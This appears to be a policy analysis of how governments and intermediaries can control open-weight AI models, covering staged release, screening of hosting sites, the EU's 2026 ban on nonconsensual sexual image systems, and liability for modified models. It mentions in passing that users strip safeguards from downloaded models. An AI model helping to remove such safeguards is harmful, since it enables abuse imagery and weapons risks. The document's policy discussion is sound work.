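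### The decision to publish

Before a model's weights are public, an enforcer has to deal with only one known company, which holds them. Tse and colleagues propose a framework in which that company would sort its models into three groups. It could publish a model whose risks would remain acceptable even if someone altered it maliciously. A riskier model would go first to approved researchers or stay on the company's servers for a time. The company would not publish a model that crossed one of the framework's red lines, such as those for biological weapons.

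Thresholds for release have to be lower than those for a hosted model with the same abilities, because the developer can't rely on filters or account bans to reduce the risk later. If the developer discovers its mistake after publication, the framework can only recommend measures for others to take.

When a developer releases a model in stages, outsiders first use it on the developer's servers, where the developer can see what they attempt and change its safeguards or its plans. Z.AI gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to more users, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. Defenders can use the time before the weights are published to find and fix weaknesses that the model would expose.

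Much of this policing is voluntary. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models are expected to carry out adversarial tests and report serious incidents even if they publish the weights. Elsewhere, one company may publish a model with minimal evaluation when another considers it too dangerous to release, as Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025. A rule on release would bind only developers within its jurisdiction, and people everywhere could still download models published by developers outside it.

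### Hosting sites and other intermediaries

Most people get open-weight models from a few large sites, which can refuse uploads, remove files and ask users who they are. Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Casper and colleagues say such sites can struggle to find models that break their rules, and that users have altered thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

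If an automatic test took one hour on one H100, testing two million models would occupy about 230 of these chips for a year, which a large company could afford. But if the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, people would have to review about 20,000 of them. Uploaders could also conceal what a model does, and a thorough test that fine-tuned each model would need far more computing time.

A site can narrow the search by looking for relatives of models it has already banned. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A developer can also hide an identifying mark in the weights. These methods could reveal that an upload under a new name is a slightly altered copy of a banned file. A determined person can defeat them, and a site can't apply them to copies that people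 exchange privately, but removing an altered model from the site makes it harder to advertise.

Cloud companies can help control larger models, which few people can run at home. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can police it like any other hosted model. If the company only rents out the machines, it knows who the customer is and how much computing capacity they rent, but normally not what the customer's model is producing. People who run smaller models on their own computers avoid these checks entirely. Gomes notes that free tools let people run compressed versions on consumer hardware.

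App stores and advertising platforms can stop a harmful service from reaching customers, and payment firms can stop it from collecting money. They don't have to know which model the service uses, since the advertisement or the product usually reveals its purpose. These measures work only against businesses that need to attract customers, not against a person who downloads a model and uses it in private.

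### The European ban of December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. It added the ban to the AI Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks the law if it has failed to take adequate precautions and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A user breaks the law only if they use the system to make such material.

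A marked-up text of the AI Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from its bans. It also shows that the Act exempts individuals from the duties of users if their activity is purely personal. The table applies these provisions to five kinds of people and companies.

| Who | Does the ban apply? | How an authority could find them |
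|---|---|---|
| Seller of a "nudification" app | Yes, this is the intended purpose | App stores, advertisements, payments |
| General image service with weak safeguards | Yes, if the outcome is foreseeable and easy to reproduce | Complaints and test requests |
| Developer of a downloadable image system | On the same test, but not if users must first modify it significantly | Testing the published files |
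| Hobbyist who uploads a version altered for this purpose | Arguable, since the law covers placing a system "on the market" | Searching hosting sites, though the name may be false |
| Person who makes images at home for private purposes | Probably not | A victim's complaint or a police investigation |

The ban is thus strongest against businesses. It puts useful pressure on the original developer, who can no longer blame users after publishing an image system that readily generates nude images of strangers. But a developer with reasonable safeguards could argue that removing them is a significant modification, and a court may have to decide whether a change that takes an expert a few minutes counts as significant. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke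 från i dag* (2026).

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, even if it is certain to be caught, and that may well be less than its profit. Authorities will achieve more against such a company by shutting down the service and cutting off its customers. The Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users through their platforms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

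National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in their own countries, will have to do much of the investigating, and they may not be ready. According to 高, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would serve as their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. More may have done so since, and a country can have a competent authority without having completed the paperwork. But when a victim is in one country and the app that produced the images is in another, the two countries' authorities need to find each other quickly. The EU AI Office can also act against banned practices, but its small staff is busy with the largest developers.

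Authorities can use other laws as well as the ban. Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators have each opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexual images. The San Francisco city attorney used an ordinary business law against websites that offered such images. Against private individuals, the main remedy is criminal law. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) mentions a British bill that would make it an offence to deal in AI models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Police would still need a reason to seize a suspect's computer, but they could then treat the model itself as evidence without having to link it to a particular image.

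### Who should answer for a modified model

When no such specific ban covers a danger, a government has to decide who is responsible if one company trains a model and another makes it dangerous. Williams and colleagues examine three approaches, which can be combined.

The most direct approach is to regulate downstream developers. If someone strips the safeguards from a model that could help make a chemical weapon, the regulator can act against that person without showing that the original developer did anything wrong. Honest companies would also learn what the law expects of them, and officials would learn from registration alone who is modifying which models. But there are many downstream developers, ranging from students to multinationals. Small ones may give up useful work, or may ignore the rules because they don't expect anyone to check. Some also know too little about the original model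 to judge the effect of their changes.

Williams and colleagues would therefore limit the duty to people who modify a model that the law already regulates. It would apply if they knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or if there were other reasons to think their change created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register and either show that the risk remained acceptable or reduce it. This would catch small but dangerous changes that the Commission's one-third guideline misses. People who modify a model for criminal purposes are unlikely to register, but failing to register would at least be an offence that officials could prove without waiting for an attack.

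Alternatively, the law could make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. There are few such developers, and they have the money and expertise to test for dangers. This can work well for a hosted model, because a developer that lets customers fine-tune on its own servers can check who they are, inspect their training data and withdraw access. It can also leave a safety margin for improvements that customers are likely to make. Williams and colleagues admit that many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. No developer can foresee every modification, and one that feared liability for all of them might forbid even useful changes. It might also move risky work to a subsidiary that counted as a separate downstream developer.

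The lightest approach is to rely on voluntary guidance and on liability for harm. It spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, and judges can deal with dangers that no legislator thought of. Courts may also use official guidance to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. But a victim would have to show which model was involved, who had modified it, and that carelessness in the modification caused the harm, which is hard without the developer's records. Voluntary guidance also does little to stop someone who intends harm, and courts award damages only after the harm is done, which is too late for the victims of a mass killing.

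Aviation rules place duties on both the original maker of an aircraft and those who modify it. An aircraft needs a certificate before it can fly commercially. If another company wants to add winglets, the upturned wing tips that save fuel, it needs a supplemental certificate, which requires testing how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just whether the new part is sound. Small changes need little or no review, while a very extensive redesign may need a new certificate.

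The same gradation would make sense for AI models, but it would be much harder to enforce. An airliner has a registration number and a known operator, and officials can ground it. A modified model has no fixed location, and its maker can give away a thousand copies before anyone checks whether it is certified. Certification is more promising for companies that sell modified models to hospitals or banks, since those customers can insist on seeing a certificate.

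Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately and, whenever governments regulate original developers, requiring those developers to consider modifications. They would add duties for downstream developers if evidence showed that modified models were causing enough harm. This order is sensible for ordinary harms, which give regulators time to learn, but it is less reassuring for catastrophic harms, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Such evidence is also hard to collect at present. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from a modification, and suspect that this is partly because the link between a modification and a harm is hard to prove.

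### The dispute over open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could make the world less safe. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Without that option, they would have to send their data to a few foreign companies. Access to those companies' models can end quickly, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

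Gomes also expects restriction to push people towards unofficial copies and providers beyond Western regulators' reach, where nobody can see what they do. Restriction might not address the right weakness, since customers can also damage the safeguards of hosted models if the provider lets them fine-tune. Gomes would rather keep weights widely available and build checks into the chips that run them. This would preserve more independence than a ban, but it would have the same delays and gaps as other chip-based checks.

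Supporters of restriction answer that open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. A provider that finds customers abusing its fine-tuning service can close the service the same day, so the weakness that Gomes describes in hosted models is much easier to repair. A developer that withholds weights now can publish them next year, but it can't take back weights that it published too early. Özcan and colleagues would still allow open release, but they would base how widely a developer may share each model on the evidence that it is safe. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that the next generation will be safe.

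Gomes' argument is strong when several equally capable models are already public, because withholding another protects hardly anyone and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool. It is much weaker for the first model that gives an amateur a dangerous new ability, because releasing that model puts the ability beyond anyone's control.

A single developer that withholds its weights can only delay the danger. If others are 3 to 12 months behind, the delay lasts until one of them publishes a similar model. A few months may be enough to repair software that a new model can break into. Preparing vaccines and hospitals for an engineered disease could take years, so for that danger nearly every developer close to the frontier would have to withhold its weights, including those in rival countries.
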